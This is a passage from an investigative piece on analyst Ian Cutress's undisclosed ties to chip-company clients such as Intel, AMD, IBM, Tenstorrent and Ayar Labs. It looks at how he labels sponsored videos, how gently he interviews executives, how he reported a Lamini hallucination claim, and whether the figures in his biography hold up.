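
IBM and Ayar Labs, which makes optical links between chips, were both on the 2025 client list. In the same interview, Cutress called Ayar Labs' latest funding round "mightily impressive" and its chief executive, Mark Wade, "our good friend". The transcript contains no notice that either company was or had been a client.

The biography lists six clients, and all of them have turned up in Cutress's public work:

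| Client in 2025 | Examples of coverage |
|---|---|
| Intel | Factory tour, April 2024; quarterly results, November 2024 |
| AMD | Quarterly results, May 2025; interview with Mark Papermaster, January 2026 |
| IBM | Video on AI models with two IBM executives, November 2023 |
| Qualcomm | Video on its laptop processors, January 2022 |
| Tenstorrent | Article subtitled "Tenstorrent scores another win", February 2024 |
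| Ayar Labs | Interview with Mark Wade, March 2024 |

There is a separate list of companies for which Cutress had made content: TSMC, Applied Materials, Lattice, Supermicro, Facebook, MediaTek and Baidu.

Neither list has dates or fees, so some of this coverage may have come before any contract. Without dates, it is also unclear whether Tenstorrent, which competes with SiFive in selling RISC-V cores, was already a client when the SiFive article appeared in October 2023. If it was, readers would have wanted to know, though that wouldn't be evidence that Tenstorrent influenced the article.

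Cutress labels individual videos inconsistently. He titled a February 2023 video about a Lattice chip a "White Paper Video". A white paper is a technical document that companies often commission as marketing, so people in the industry would probably understand the label, but other viewers might not. The opening of the IBM video's description includes the two executives' names and a link to an IBM page, but no statement about whether IBM paid. For a July 2025 video about the start-up Efficient Computer, Cutress wrote "Not a sponsored video", which is useful, but viewers most need a clear label when a company has paid.

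Disclosure matters more for articles on company results, because some readers own shares. Cutress alone signed the May 2025 article on Lattice's results, subtitled "Steady Recovery with Expanding Portfolio". He may have been right about the recovery, but a shareholder would still want a disclosure alongside the article that he had made content for Lattice.

Cutress discloses his clients in a public biography, but gives only their names and the word "independent". He doesn't explain there how he keeps what a chip company tells him in confidence separate from what he tells investors. In the comments under the Gelsinger interview, two readers attack Gelsinger's record at Intel, and nobody mentions Ayar Labs.

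The argument for working this closely with companies is that it helps an analyst ask better questions. In *An Interview with AMD CTO Mark Papermaster*, Cutress drew on ten years of conversations with AMD's engineers. Mike Clark, who led the design of AMD's Zen processors, had told him that the first Zen chips back from the factory worked only when cooled below freezing. Cutress asked Papermaster about this, which he could not have done from a press release, and Papermaster confirmed that the first version had problems. Cutress also keeps a list of about 150 AI chip efforts, which Gelsinger asked to see when he heard about it.

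The same interview with Papermaster shows the risk. Cutress asked about decisions AMD regretted. Papermaster replied that a few had been wrong but named none, and Cutress didn't press him. Cutress also didn't ask about ROCm, AMD's software for AI chips, which has long trailed Nvidia's. He had discussed ROCm in a video in June 2025, so he wasn't avoiding the subject altogether. But an analyst who needs executives to keep talking to him has a reason to go easy on them in person, whether or not they are clients.

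A June 2024 article about Lamini, a start-up that isn't on either list, has the same weakness. SemiWiki partly reprinted it as *The Necessary Step to AI Revenue*. Cutress wrote it the day after visiting Lamini's offices, and reported that the company's new method reduced hallucinations (false statements by a language model) by "a conservative 95%". He explained the problem clearly and tested it himself by asking a small model for the birthday of Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive. The model gave the right year but the day and month of the transistor's discovery. This shows only that models make mistakes, not that Lamini's method prevents them, and the word "conservative" makes a company's claim about its own product sound safer than he had shown it to be.

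There are also reasons to doubt that clients get special treatment. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm compete with one another, so flattering one could annoy the others. Nvidia is on neither list, yet Smith subtitled the February 2025 article on its results "It prints money!" A few subtitles are weak evidence, though, and rivalry between clients wouldn't stop an analyst from being too kind to the whole industry. Anyone with the contract dates could compare how Cutress wrote about a company before and after it became a client.

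### Checking the biography

The biography's dates for Cutress's doctorate (2011) and his years at AnandTech match other records. Its claim that he used "the first generation of CUDA", Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, is partly right. Two of the cards in his thesis, the GTX 280 and the Quadro FX 580, belong to the first family of Nvidia designs that could run CUDA, but the GTX 460, which produced his fastest random-walk results, belongs to the second.

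The figure of more than 160,000 subscribers across all platforms is plausible. Going by LunarCrush's numbers, the YouTube channel had between 134,000 and 143,000 followers in mid-2025, which leaves roughly 17,000 to 26,000 for the other platforms. But the total counts a person who follows Cutress on two platforms twice, so the number of people is smaller.

The biography is the only source for the claim of over a billion views. If every engagement with the Intel factory tour was a view, Cutress would need about 4,700 videos as popular as that one to reach a billion. The total probably also includes views outside YouTube, such as on AnandTech articles or social media posts, but there is no breakdown. The biography is also the only source for the claim that he was once second in the world at competitive overclocking, and it doesn't give a year or name the ranking.
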